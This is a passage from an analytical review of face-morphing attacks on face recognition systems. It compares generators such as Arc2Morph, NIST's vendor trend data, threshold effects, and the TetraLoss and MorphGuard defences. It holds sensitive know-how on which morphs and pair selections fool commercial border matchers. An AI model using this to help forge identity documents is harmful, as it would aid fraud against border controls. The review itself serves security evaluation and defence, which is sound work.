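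The midpoint of two ArcFace embeddings is the ideal morph for ArcFace, which suggests mixing the embeddings directly. The Bologna researchers tried this, and it worked slightly less well than mixing the codes one step later. On a weighted average of the MAP table, which runs from 0 to 1, mixing embeddings scored 0.978 on their first collection and 0.854 on their second, compared with 0.984 and 0.886 for mixing codes. Those scores come from commercial matchers, whose midpoints may differ from ArcFace's.

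The three matchers were among the top performers in NIST's tests of ordinary face recognition. The researchers set each one to an FMR of 0.1% with the threshold that its vendor recommended. They made morphs of the same pairs of people that existing collections of landmark morphs had used, so that they could compare the methods directly. One collection came from FEI, a set of photographs of 200 real people. The other was MONOT, whose 254 people are computer-generated. With a single probe per contributor, these shares of the morphs matched both people:

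| Method | FEI, at least one matcher | FEI, all three | MONOT, at least one matcher | MONOT, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc2Morph | 99.9% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 63.6% |
| FaceFusion landmark | 99.7% | 95.9% | 94.1% | 74.0% |
| FaceMorpher landmark | 97.9% | 74.0% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| Earlier Bologna landmark method | 98.4% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 67.4% |

On FEI, Arc2Morph beat all seven landmark methods in the comparison. On MONOT, it was the best at fooling at least one matcher, but the three landmark methods in the table did better at fooling all three. (The text of *Arc2Morph* mentions only the first two of them.)

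The Bologna researchers attribute the lower rates on MONOT to the synthetic people, whose pictures vary more than photographs of a real person. That variation would make every morph harder to match, but FaceMorpher's success rate on all three matchers hardly changed between the collections, while Arc2Morph's fell by 35 percentage points. The particular pairs, or the way Arc2Face reproduces synthetic faces, may also have contributed.

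The comparison with landmark methods may favour Arc2Morph. The landmark collections include both even blends and ones in which one person has a 30% share, and uneven blends usually succeed less often. Arc2Morph makes even blends by default. If all of its morphs were even, some of its lead on FEI would come from the proportions of the blend.

This does not affect the more alarming result, that all three matchers did badly. FaceMorpher is a free landmark program that predates these generators, and 97.9% of its morphs on FEI fooled at least one of the matchers. Products that lead in ordinary accuracy tests can therefore have a very wide attack window at the FMR that Frontex recommends. The test cannot show whether they are more vulnerable than less accurate products, because it included no weaker product for comparison and reported no FNMRs.

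### Probes from the same generator

MONOT also provides ten "in the wild" pictures of each person, meant to imitate live captures at an airport gate. In tests against these pictures, 99.9% of the Arc2Morph morphs fooled all three matchers when each contributor needed at least one successful attempt, and 84.3% did when all ten attempts by both contributors had to succeed.

The second figure is more revealing. Requiring ten matches out of ten is much stricter than requiring one out of one, yet the success rate was higher than the 63.6% for a single ordinary portrait. Extra chances to match cannot explain this, and neither can the matchers or their thresholds, which did not change.

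The explanation is that the probes also came from Arc2Face. The generator starts from an embedding and must fill in whatever the embedding leaves out, such as the exact texture of the skin. It fills these gaps in its own way for both the morph and the supposed gate pictures, so the two have more in common than a passport photo and a live capture would. The Bologna researchers acknowledge that this inflated their results.

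A more realistic test used photographs of 60 people from working border gates, some of them at the Lisbon and Athens airports. It included six matchers, the three commercial ones plus MagFace, AdaFace and CurricularFace. Arc2Morph again had a higher attack potential than every competing method, including the landmark ones, both in this test and on a second collection with 150 people. The method's strength therefore does not depend on generated probes, although its near-perfect rates on MONOT do.

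### Newer generators in 2026

*DCMorph* (Chettaoui, Caldeira and colleagues, April 2026) presented a diffusion method that feeds the identity features of both contributors into the generator while it removes the noise. Of the methods compared, it had the highest success rate on all four matchers at both thresholds tested.

*MorphUNet* (Rizwan, Atito and colleagues, July 2026) presents a generator that, during denoising, attends to each contributor's identity information separately before combining it. The software then compares each candidate image with both contributors and favours the one whose lower similarity score is highest, which is another way of directly targeting what MMPMR counts. In a test with six matchers, 91.9% of the morphs from FEI and 88.6% of those from the London portraits fooled at least three, higher rates than StableMorph, MIPGAN-II or MorDIFF achieved.

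The 91.9% is not comparable with Arc2Morph's 98.7% on FEI. One figure counts morphs that fooled at least three of six matchers, and the other counts morphs that fooled all three matchers in a different group.

### What a rising success rate can mean

Results from different years are even harder to compare. In a 2020 test by Venkatesh and colleagues, 39% of StyleGAN morphs fooled ArcFace. In 2026, 98.7% of Arc2Morph's pictures fooled three commercial products at once. Both tests used a nominal FMR of 0.1%, but nearly everything else about them differed, so the higher rate is not good evidence that matchers had become more vulnerable.

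The studies in this section show how far success rates can move while the matcher stays the same:

| What changed | Matcher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, from MIPGAN-II to Greedy-DiM | ElasticFace | 65.2% | 100% |
| Pairs, from random to chosen with MagFace | ArcFace | 27% | 67% |
| Threshold, from an FMR of 0.1% to 1%, for MIPGAN-II morphs | ElasticFace | 77.8% | 95.3% |
| Probes, from one portrait to ten generated pictures that must all match | Three commercial matchers | 63.6% | 84.3% |

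Apparently identical tests can give different results in different laboratories. *MorDIFF* and *Greedy-DiM* both test ElasticFace on MIPGAN-I morphs from the same public collection at a nominal FMR of 0.1%, but *MorDIFF* reports an MMPMR of 84.5% and *Greedy-DiM* reports 66.5%. The two teams may have cropped the pictures differently or set their thresholds on different faces. Since results for the same matcher can differ by 18 points between papers, a difference of a few points between matchers in separate papers doesn't show that one resists morphs better.

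Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, but the studies differ in what they hold fixed. Blasingame and Liu used the same pairs and thresholds for all twelve methods, as the Bologna team did within each collection and with each set of probes. Their experiments can show that one generator is stronger than another. *StableMorph* also keeps its matchers and FMR the same while the generator changes. Kessler and colleagues varied the pairs, the morphing software and the matcher separately, so theirs is the only one of these studies that can measure all three effects. Its weakness is that the commercial thresholds were not set on the same faces as the other thresholds.

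*MorDIFF*, *Greedy-DiM* and the study by Kessler and colleagues also report results for individual matchers on the same morphs. These results come closer to isolating the effect of the matcher, but only Kessler and colleagues report how many genuine pairs each matcher rejected, and only for the open-source matchers. *Arc2Morph* combines the results for the three commercial products, so readers can't tell which one resisted best.

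None of these experiments compares an older version of a product with a newer one. Marriott and colleagues came close by testing two matcher designs on the same morphs, but they did so before the generators described here existed. NIST compares many commercial matchers at a common FMR of 0.01%, which removes much of the uncertainty about thresholds and generators. However, a fixed collection of morphs becomes outdated. A new matcher may reject more of the old morphs than its predecessor did and still accept nearly all the morphs from a newer generator such as Arc2Morph.

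## Independent tests of commercial matchers over time

NIST can follow one company's matcher from version to version, which none of the laboratory experiments does, because developers have been sending it new versions for years. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, the NIST computer scientist Mei Ngan showed graphs for five leading developers at an online workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, their matchers had become much better at recognising genuine pairs but little or no better at resisting morphs. A day earlier at the same workshop, Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna had presented early results suggesting that matchers were getting better at resisting morphs.

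Both findings concern matchers, not morph detectors, but they probably rest on different thresholds and different morphs.

### How NIST plots accuracy against vulnerability

NIST opened its morph test in June 2018. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) describe the set-up in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers. NIST compares each morph with other photographs of the two contributors, which avoids the main weakness of the IDEMIA experiment. It also keeps the test images secret so that developers cannot tune their software to them.

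For its plot of matchers, NIST sets every threshold at an FMR of 0.01%, or one pair of strangers in 10,000. The horizontal axis gives the FNMR on ordinary photographs and the vertical axis gives the MMPMR, so each matcher becomes a single point. The corners have these meanings:

| | Few genuine pairs rejected (left) | Many genuine pairs rejected (right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Many morphs accepted (top)** | Accurate but vulnerable | Poor on both measures |
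| **Few morphs accepted (bottom)** | The goal | Resistant but inaccurate |

A matcher that gives low scores to both genuine pairs and morphs can appear in the bottom right corner even if it has no special ability to resist morphs.

Each point also represents only one threshold. Raising the threshold would move the point down and to the right. Two points far apart on the plot may therefore belong to matchers that would perform about equally well at the same FNMR.

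NIST plots results for both general-purpose matchers from its main face recognition test and entries to its morph test, which aims at resistance to morphs. It warns that the general-purpose matchers are "not necessarily designed to handle morphed photos" and gives their results only as a point of reference. For a border agency that buys a general-purpose matcher, though, those results are more relevant than the results for the morph test entries.

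### The record from 2020 to 2024

The March 2020 report by Ngan and colleagues shows the problem in graphs of scores from four leading matchers, labelled A to D. Each graph has separate curves for genuine pairs, pairs of different people, and morphs compared with their contributors. The curves for morphs and genuine pairs overlapped, and a "significant percentage" of the morph comparisons passed the threshold.

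These graphs cannot be used to start a trend in MMPMR. Their threshold gave an FMR of 0.1%, ten times the rate used in the later plots. They also show each comparison separately, so a morph that matches only one contributor still adds to the scores above the threshold.

In October 2020, Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem* quoted Ngan as saying that, at the moment, "the more accurate the algorithm, the more vulnerable it is to morphing attacks". Matchers that rejected more morphs mostly also rejected more genuine pairs.

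Two years later, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, singled out two general-purpose matchers on the plot. A third matcher on their slides, which a developer had entered in the morph test, is useful for comparison because they describe it as a generic face recognition algorithm:

| Matcher, at an FMR of 0.01% | FNMR | MMPMR |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 (Japan) | under 1% | 24% |
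| tinkoff-001 (Russia) | 2.4% | 11% |
| visteam-003 | 1.2% | 39% |

The first two fit Ngan's rule. Tinkoff's matcher accepted less than half as many morphs as Cybercore's but rejected more than twice as many genuine pairs. Tightening Cybercore's threshold until it also rejected 2.4% of genuine pairs would bring its MMPMR below 24%, and perhaps below 11%. The figures therefore don't show that Tinkoff's matcher was better at telling morphs from genuine pairs.

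Cybercore and Visteam are an exception to the pattern that more accurate matchers accept more morphs. Cybercore's matcher rejected fewer genuine pairs than Visteam's and also accepted fewer morphs. So accuracy did not determine vulnerability, even at the same nominal FMR. None of these results is reassuring for a border agency, since even Tinkoff's matcher accepted about one morph in nine.

In the 2022 slides, NIST also began to follow vendors over time instead of only comparing them with each other. The slides chart the MMPMR and FNMR of successive versions submitted from 2019 to 2022 by CloudWalk, IDEMIA, Neurotechnology, Paravision, PSL and Rank One. Ngan's overall message had not changed. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports from the talk that more accurate algorithms "tend to be particularly vulnerable".

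Grother, Ngan and Watson state in *NIST Symposium*, a set of slides from 2024, that every modern algorithm tested by NIST was vulnerable to morphs. NIST tests software that developers send it, but the slides also report the same vulnerability in the operational matchers that other parts of the US government had tested.

### Five developers over seven years

Ngan's 2026 graphs covered Cognitec, IDEMIA, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC (formerly Rank One). Three of these companies also appear in the 2022 charts. Biometric Update reports the direction of the trends but not the rates, so it is unclear how much "little if at all" means, or whether the five companies differed.

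The contrast between the two trends also depends on how change is measured. Suppose a developer cut its FNMR from 2% to 0.2% and its MMPMR from 90% to 80%. The FNMR fell by a factor of ten and the MMPMR by only about a ninth, so on a logarithmic scale the first improvement looks large and the second is barely visible. On a linear scale, the MMPMR improvement looks larger, because it fell by 10 percentage points and the FNMR by only 1.8. The 2022 slides plot their trends on both kinds of scale. For security, the level of susceptibility matters more than how much it has changed, and Ngan concluded in 2026 that the most accurate matchers were still highly susceptible.

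The result is still the best available evidence on the main question, because it comes from independent tests of the same companies' systems over several years. It suggests that ordinary progress in face recognition will not solve the morphing problem by itself and, less clearly, that progress makes the problem worse.

### Differences between vendors and changes within one

Busch (2023) gives the argument behind that claim in *Face Image Morphing*. A better matcher has a lower FNMR at a given FMR, such as 0.01%, so it tolerates larger differences between two photographs and is therefore more vulnerable to morphs.

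The slides by Grother and colleagues include an example of this tolerance that doesn't involve morphing. They compare two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, in which he looks very different. Two matchers from 2014 failed to match them. One gave a score so low that a threshold at that level would also have accepted 48% of pairs of strangers. An IDEMIA matcher from 2021 and a Paravision matcher from 2022 both gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

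The last step is the weak point in Busch's argument. A matcher could learn to ignore hair and age while relying more on features that distinguish people. It would then tolerate more change in the same person without necessarily tolerating more of somebody else's face. Whether real matchers have developed this way is an empirical question that comparing different vendors' products cannot answer.

An invented example shows why. Three vendors each submit a matcher in 2019 and a better one in 2026, and NIST tests all six at the same FMR:

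| Vendor | FNMR, 2019 | MMPMR, 2019 | FNMR, 2026 | MMPMR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 60% | 1.0% | 55% |
| B | 1.5% | 75% | 0.5% | 70% |
| C | 0.8% | 90% | 0.2% | 85% |

Between the two years, every vendor's matcher became more accurate and accepted a smaller share of morphs. Within each year, though, the more accurate matchers accepted more morphs, so someone who saw only one year's results might conclude that greater accuracy increases vulnerability. The differences between vendors might have little to do with accuracy and come instead from their training data or how they prepare photographs.

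Much of a correlation across vendors can also come from very inaccurate matchers. The horizontal axis of NIST's 2022 plot extends to an FNMR of 50%, and no border agency would use a matcher that rejected half of all rightful holders. The study by Kessler and colleagues had the same problem with DeepFace.

Ngan's five developers provide a better test of Busch's argument. If greater accuracy always increased vulnerability at a fixed FMR, their MMPMRs should have risen as their miss rates fell markedly. Biometric Update mentions no such rise. This does not completely refute the argument, because a matcher that already accepted nearly every morph in 2019 could hardly have accepted more. Better separation may also have kept out as many additional morphs as lower thresholds let in.

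Even a trend within one company does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because between 2019 and 2026 the developer may have replaced the neural network, the training photographs and the software that crops the face. The trend shows how that company's products changed, which is what a buyer needs to know, but not which replacement was responsible.

### The threshold behind the trend

NIST fixes the FMR, so the threshold can fall with every new version. Ngan's trend therefore corresponds to the first half of the IDEMIA experiment, where the newer matcher had mixed results, rather than the second half, where the researchers fixed the FNMR and the results were much more favourable.

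NIST's other results suggest that operators can now raise thresholds a lot without turning away many more rightful holders. Grother and colleagues show that Rank One's FNMR at an FMR of one in a million fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. That FMR is a hundred times stricter than the one in the morph plot. On the photographs used to measure those FNMRs, an operator of the 2023 version could move from the morph plot's FMR to the stricter one and turn away fewer than 200 additional rightful holders in every 100,000. Live captures at a gate are often poorer, so the increase there could be larger.

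When Apila tightened EdgeFace's FMR by the same factor, hardly any landmark morphs still succeeded. The geometry suggests that very good morphs would be harder to stop. For the hypothetical newer matcher used earlier, whose scores for pairs of different people have a standard deviation of 0.08, tightening the FMR from one in 10,000 to one in a million would raise the threshold from about 0.30 to 0.38. The ideal morph would score 0.57 and still pass easily. Real scores have more high outliers than a bell curve, partly because some people have close lookalikes, so a real threshold might rise further.

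NIST already has the scores to settle this for its own morphs. It could set each version's threshold to reject, say, 1% of genuine pairs, calculate the MMPMR, and plot it against submission date. If the MMPMR fell steeply over time, Ngan's flat trend would mainly reflect the choice of threshold. If it stayed flat, developers would have made little progress in separating morphs from genuine pairs.

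A fixed FMR is still a reasonable choice, since European rules and guidelines specify one. Operators also have reasons not to make matching stricter, even when a better matcher would allow it. Ngan and Grother write that gates with many travellers and little fraud generally run at settings that minimise false rejections. They also suggest that an airport which adds a morph detector might make its matcher slightly less strict, to offset the extra travellers the detector stops. At such gates, a better matcher could shorten queues without reducing the number of successful morphs.

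### Twins and other lookalikes

Ngan also suggested in 2026 that if developers concentrated on "the twins problem", the morphing problem "may naturally go away". The two problems are related because twins and morphs both resemble the right person much more than a random stranger does.

Commercial matchers still falsely match some twins and other siblings. The 2024 slides by Grother and colleagues show IDEMIA's version 009 and Paravision's version 010 falsely matching siblings at scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. In slides from 2025, NIST reported the same kind of error by IDEMIA's version 011 and Paravision's version 013, both on a pair of twins and on Ngan and her sister. The examples are too few to measure a rate, but they show that a matcher can falsely match lookalikes even when its FMR, which NIST calculates from pairs of different people in general,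 is very low.

A matcher that could tell twins apart would not automatically resist morphs. If it placed twins' embeddings at right angles, as it does with unrelated people, an ideal morph of the twins would work as well as an ideal morph of any two unrelated people. At a fixed FMR, the threshold might not rise, because twins make up a tiny share of random pairs. Ngan's suggestion is more plausible for ordinary morphs than for ideal ones, because a matcher would need fine details of the face to tell twins apart, and blending two photographs tends to blur or average those details.

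### Which morphs NIST uses

A trend also depends on the attacks in the test. These are some of the sets that Ngan and colleagues described in 2020:

| Set | Morphs | How people made them |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 1,183 | Free online tool, with visible flaws |
| Global and local, four sets | 1,346 in each | Automated blending of the whole picture or the face alone |
| University of Bologna, version 1 | 2,464 | Automated research software |
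| Manual | 323 | Commercial tools and work by hand |
| Printed and scanned | 61 | Bologna morphs, printed and scanned again |

Where the proportions are known, these morphs are even blends, which generally favours the attack, but the choice of pairs does not favour it. For several sets, including the four global and local ones, the researchers matched people by sex and ethnicity, and their description mentions no search for similar faces. Kessler and colleagues found that pairs chosen by similarity succeed much more often, so a careful attacker could probably make more effective morphs than many of NIST's.

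The website morphs can still be a threat despite their visible flaws. A passport official might notice a smudge around the hair, but a matcher measures similarity, and the smudge may not affect its result. Morphs made with the free program FaceMorpher, for instance, did well against leading commercial matchers in the Bologna team's test.

Small sets of morphs limit how precisely NIST can measure a change. An MMPMR of 80% is uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction on 323 morphs, and by about ten on 61. Running both versions of a matcher on the same morphs measures the difference between them more precisely, but an improvement of two or three points could still be due to chance.

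NIST also adds new kinds of morph as they appear. Its 2022 slides list MIPGAN-II morphs, and by May 2026 it had added two diffusion methods. This keeps the test relevant but makes a seven-year trend harder to interpret. Real progress could be hidden if newer matchers faced harder morphs than older ones did, but testing all versions only on the older sets would leave out the attacks that now matter most. NIST could avoid both problems by running every version on every set and plotting a separate trend for each set. This would be worthwhile because, as Ngan and Grother point out, matchers differ in how they respond to different morphing methods.

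### Franco's early results

Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports from Franco's talk that face recognition systems are "getting better at detecting morph attacks". Here this means that matchers reject more morphs, although the wording could also refer to morph detectors. The meaning is clear from the programme of the European Association for Biometrics' *Face Morphing Workshop* (2026), which lists Franco's talk, "MAP (ISO) and FRSs" (FRSs are face recognition systems), in a session on the vulnerabilities of humans and systems. The talks on detectors came in a separate session after the break.

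Neither the news report nor the programme gives a threshold, and the study behind the talk does not seem to have been published. The Bologna group's published work with MAP uses an FMR of 0.1%, which *Arc2Morph*, co-written by Franco, calls the reference operating point for electronic travel documents. If the new study also uses 0.1%, its FMR is ten times NIST's.

*Arc2Morph* is the closest published study, but it does not compare older and newer matchers. For its tests on FEI and MONOT, it used the same three commercial systems as an earlier study of MONOT so that it could compare morphing methods fairly, so its results cannot show whether matchers have improved.

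If a complete set of MAP tables had lower entries for newer matchers than for older ones, the newer group would be harder to fool at the thresholds in use. But MAP does not identify the matchers, so one much-improved product could account for most of the change. The vendors might also have recommended stricter thresholds for their newer versions, and MAP does not count the rightful holders whom those thresholds would turn away.

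Franco's results and Ngan's may both be right. "Little if at all" allows for a small improvement, and they probably tested different products on different morphs. For now Ngan's finding deserves more weight, because it covers matchers from five named developers over seven years and includes both their errors on genuine pairs and their vulnerability to morphs. Franco's is preliminary, and no figures are available to check it.

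Franco's other claim, that attacks are evolving too, has firmer support. In *Arc2Morph*'s tests on FEI, the new generator fooled all three commercial matchers far more often than FaceMorpher did with the same pairs of people. To show that matchers are also improving, researchers would have to test older and newer versions of the same products on one set of morphs and report each version's FNMR.

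## Matchers trained to resist morphs

A matcher ordinarily learns to tell different people apart from training data that contains no morphs. A developer can add morphs to that data and teach the matcher to separate them from their contributors, much as Andrews and colleagues suggested in 2019. *Robustness of Deep Learning Based Face Recognition Under Morphing Attacks*, by Medvedev and Gonçalves, distinguishes this from morph detection. The matcher still only compares two faces, but a morph becomes less likely to match.

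The two methods described here have had limited success. TetraLoss cut the acceptance of landmark morphs by almost two thirds at a fixed FMR, but a stricter threshold on the matcher without this training did about as well. MorphGuard lowered the success rates of morphing attacks by a few percentage points in most settings.

### TetraLoss

The developers of TetraLoss, at Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany, wanted to break the "morphing attack paradox", the tendency of more accurate matchers to accept more morphs. Their method leaves the existing matcher alone and adds a small network behind it. This adapter takes the matcher's embedding of 512 numbers and returns a new one of the same length. It receives nothing else, so it cannot use any detail of the photograph that the matcher has already discarded. Each training example has four inputs:

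- the anchor *a*, a photograph of one person
- the positive *p*, another photograph of that person, which stands in for the live capture at a gate
- the negative *n*, a photograph of a stranger
- the morph *x*, which blends the anchor's person with someone other than the stranger.

The adapter changes the embeddings of the anchor, the stranger and the morph. The positive keeps its original embedding, because a live capture is known to be genuine. For each example, training tries to reduce

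$$L=\max\bigl\{d(a,p)+\alpha-\min[d(a,n),\,d(a,x)],\;0\bigr\}$$

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. The loss falls when the two photographs of one person move closer together, or when the nearer of the stranger and the morph moves further from the anchor. Suppose the positive is at a distance of 0.6, the morph at 0.9 and the stranger at 1.4. The morph is nearer, so training pushes it away until it is as far off as the stranger. From then on, training has to push both.

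The developers set α to 3. Two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the loss never reaches zero and training keeps pushing embeddings apart. The formula treats one contributor at a time. A variant that averages the losses for both contributors gave similar results.

The developers included the stranger to protect ordinary accuracy. When they trained with only the anchor, positive and morph, the adapted ArcFace accepted just 8% of morph comparisons at an FMR of 0.1%, but rejected 17% of genuine pairs. With the stranger included, it rejected about 1% of them.

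The adapters were trained on FERET photographs and landmark morphs made with OpenCV and FaceMorpher. They were tested on a different collection, FRGC, with 964 morphs from each of two other landmark tools, FaceFusion and the University of Bologna's software. The matchers were ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace, each in a larger and a smaller version.

*TetraLoss* does not report MMPMR. It gives the share of morph comparisons that the matcher accepts, so a morph that matches only one contributor also adds to the total. These are the results for the larger ArcFace. The original matcher's acceptance rates are approximate, because the paper gives them only as a sum with an FNMR close to zero:

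| FMR | Original: morphs accepted | Original: FNMR | Adapted: morphs accepted | Adapted: FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76% | near 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 58% | near 0% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 28% | near 0% | 6% | 10% |

Within each row, the adapter makes a large difference. But an operator could instead keep the original matcher and tighten its FMR from 0.1% to 0.001%. The original matcher would then accept about 28% of morph comparisons, about the same as the adapted matcher at 0.1%, and would reject slightly fewer genuine travellers. For the larger MagFace, the stricter threshold did slightly better than the adapter, with 25% of morph comparisons accepted against 27%. For AdaFace, it did somewhat worse, with 32% accepted against 27%.

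The adapted matcher's morph acceptance rate can fall further, to 14% if the operator tolerates an FNMR of 3%, or to 6% at an FNMR of 10%. The paper does not show how many morphs the original would accept at those FNMRs. The developers argue, citing earlier work on similar data, that stricter thresholds would make the original reject too many genuine travellers, but that had not happened in their own test even at an FMR of 0.001%. A plot of morph acceptance against FNMR for both versions, like the one Marriott and colleagues drew, would show whether the adapter adds anything that a stricter threshold does not.

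At the strictest setting, the adapter made the smaller ArcFace worse. Its FNMR rose from near zero to 29%, and the sum of its two error rates rose from 25% to 32%.

The developers also tried averaging each matcher's scores with those of a morph detector. This hardly helped the original matchers. It lowered the scores of morphs but also those of strangers, so the threshold for a given FMR fell too and the morphs still passed. Averaging did help the adapted matchers at an FMR of 0.001%, where the error sum for the larger ArcFace fell from 16% to 10%.

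The gain carried over to new people and to morphing tools absent from training, although the developers had used Bologna morphs of FERET faces to check progress during training. Only FaceFusion was entirely new, and the paper does not give FaceFusion's results separately. All four tools blend photographs by landmarks, so the experiment provides no evidence about GAN or diffusion morphs, or about newer generators such as Arc2Morph.

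### MorphGuard

In *MorphGuard*, Medvedev and Gonçalves change how the matcher learns. Many matchers are trained by classification, where the network must identify which of several thousand people a photograph shows. A morph does not fit this task because it has two correct answers.

They solve this by giving the network two classification layers. They divide the people in the training data into two groups and make morphs only across the groups. For a morph, the first layer has to recognise the contributor from one group, and the second layer the contributor from the other. For a genuine photograph, both layers have to give the same answer.

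Each layer compares the embedding with one learned direction per person. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the embedding and the correct directions in the two layers, the loss for one image is

$$L=-\log p_1-\log p_2,\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\kappa\cos(\theta_k+m)}}{e^{\kappa\cos(\theta_k+m)}+\sum_{j}e^{\kappa\cos\theta_{k,j}}}$$

Here κ is a fixed scale, and the sum runs over all the wrong people in layer *k*. The margin *m*, which comes from ArcFace, is added to the correct angle, so the network has to bring the embedding closer to the right person. Genuine photographs have a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. For morphs, Medvedev and Gonçalves tried margins from 0.2 to 0.6 and preferred 0.4, which lets morphs stay a little further from their contributors' directions.

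This formula trains the network to recognise both contributors in a morph. Unlike TetraLoss, it doesn't directly push the morph away from them, so any separation has to arise indirectly. In principle, the network could use half of the embedding for each layer. The two halves would then represent the same person for a genuine photograph but different people for a morph. The morph would score about 0.5 against either contributor, below the 0.71 of the ideal morph. Medvedev and Gonçalves did not test whether their network does this.

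Researchers trained a compact network, ConvNeXt Tiny, on about 500,000 photographs from the VGGFace2 collection. They added roughly 250,000 blended images from each of three methods: landmark blending, StyleGAN and a diffusion autoencoder. Some of these were "selfmorphs", which blend two photographs of one person and count as genuine. Including selfmorphs stops the network from simply learning to recognise the marks of blending.

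Medvedev and Gonçalves tested the networks on their MorFacing benchmark, with thresholds set for an FNMR of 1%. Two of its six kinds of morph come from neural implicit morphing (NIM), a method absent from training, although one of the two blends the faces with a type of diffusion autoencoder that was used in training. The table gives the MMPMRs for two experiments. In the first, both networks were trained on morphs, and only the margin for morphs differed. In the second, they adapted a network trained only on genuine photographs, using morphs and the lower margin.

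| Morphs | Equal margins | Lower margin for morphs | Genuine photographs only | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark, basic | 88.6% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| Landmark, background restored | 85.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| StyleGAN | 84.3% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 86.0% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| NIM, image blending | 82.4% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| NIM, diffusion blending | 87.6% | 85.3% | 87.8% | 86.6% |

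The lower margin reduced the MMPMR by one to three percentage points. The reduction held for the NIM morphs, but about four in five morphs still succeeded. Raising the margin slightly, to 0.55, worked better at this FNMR, cutting the MMPMR by 6.6 points on the first kind of NIM morph. Medvedev and Gonçalves chose 0.4 because it did best overall when they added MMPMR and FNMR. Adapting the finished network had almost no effect, with three of the six rates falling and three rising.

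When Medvedev and Gonçalves trained from scratch, ordinary accuracy improved on the benchmark's portraits and fell slightly on LFW. At an FMR of 0.1%, the FNMR on the portraits was 31.5% with equal margins and 15.7% with the lower one, while on LFW it rose from 9.9% to 10.6%. All six unequal margins, whether higher or lower, did better than the equal one on the portraits. They conclude that any imbalance helps, but they report only one result per setting, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the improvement. After adaptation, the FNMR on the portraits rose from 27.7% to 30.5%, although the paper's text describes an improvement.

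These networks are far less accurate than good modern matchers. The same training might help a stronger matcher more, or less.

An ideal morph would lie at the midpoint between the embeddings of two faces. Both methods can make it harder to produce an image whose embedding lies there, but neither can remove the midpoint itself. Neither *TetraLoss* nor *MorphGuard* tests morphs optimised against the newly trained matcher, though Kelly and colleagues successfully attacked ElasticFace by optimising morphs against it.

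### NIST's track for morph-resistant matchers

NIST's morph test has a track for matchers designed to resist morphs. In 2022, Ngan and colleagues reported results for two entries from the University of Coimbra, where Medvedev and Gonçalves developed their methods. At an FMR of 0.01%, visteam_001 accepted only 4.8% of morphs but missed 11.2% of genuine matches, while visteam_003 missed 1.2% of genuine matches but accepted 39% of morphs.

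The NIST team labelled visteam_001 "morph resistant" and visteam_003 a generic matcher. Visteam_001 accepted about an eighth as many morphs as visteam_003 but rejected about nine times as many genuine pairs. It would turn away 11,200 of every 100,000 honest travellers.

The IDEMIA experiment with a stricter threshold suggests that raising the threshold on visteam_003 might have had much the same effect. A low MMPMR with a high FNMR is therefore weak evidence that a matcher is especially resistant to morphs. In the same NIST results, the general-purpose matcher tinkoff-001 had a better balance, with an MMPMR and FNMR that add up to 13.4%, compared with 16.0% for visteam_001.

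NIST tests compiled software, so outsiders cannot credit the result to a particular training method. Both entries predate the MorphGuard paper by more than two years.

There is no clear sign of a later entry that combines the resistance of visteam_001 with the accuracy of visteam_003. The track was still open in May 2026, according to Biometric Update. In updates posted between January 2025 and January 2026, NIST announced new entries from the German company secunet, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Vision-Box, but did not describe any of them as a morph-resistant matcher.

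### Do identical twins pose the same problem?

Ngan's hope that solving the twins problem would also solve the morphing problem suggests another way to train matchers, but developers are still far from solving the twins problem. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested matchers on photographs of 698 pairs of twins, most of them from an annual twins festival. They set each matcher's threshold to give an FMR of 0.01% on unrelated people of the same sex.

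Five of the most accurate matchers, from SenseTime, Paravision, PSL and IDEMIA, each accepted 99.5% or 99.6% of identical-twin pairs at that threshold. They also accepted 78% to 85% of same-sex fraternal pairs but only 3% to 16% of opposite-sex ones. Each pair's festival photographs were taken on the same day, which may have raised the scores a little. A few matchers rejected identical twins, but they also failed to match photographs of the same person.

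Matchers that did better on ordinary photographs did no better on same-sex twins, and NIST's morph trend likewise showed no benefit from general progress. NIST has since set up a separate twins test, which Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* lists among the agency's specialised assessments.

Identical twins do not need a morph, because either can usually pass as the other with an ordinary passport photo. Their scores against each other are about as high as genuine scores. A stricter threshold can stop some morphs, but Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that no practical threshold could tell identical twins apart.

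A few scores from one matcher, IDEMIA's version 011, illustrate the difference. In *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, Grother (2025) shows a morph scoring 4,215 against one contributor and 6,458 against the other. Two pairs of siblings, at least one pair of them twins, scored 4,883 and 9,397. Fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach even the lowest of these scores. In other slides, Grother reports that the same matcher gave the two dissimilar photographs of John Lennon a score of 6,804. A threshold of 5,000 would accept Lennon and stop the morph, because its weaker score is too low, but it would still accept one pair of siblings. These are only examples, and other morphs may score higher.

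Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks*, brought the two problems together by morphing 16 pairs of identical twins and 16 pairs of unusually similar-looking people. For comparison, they morphed other pairs from the same two collections. They used a landmark tool and tested ArcFace and Cognitec at an FMR of 0.1%. The table gives the success rates for even blends and for blends in which one person had a 30% share:

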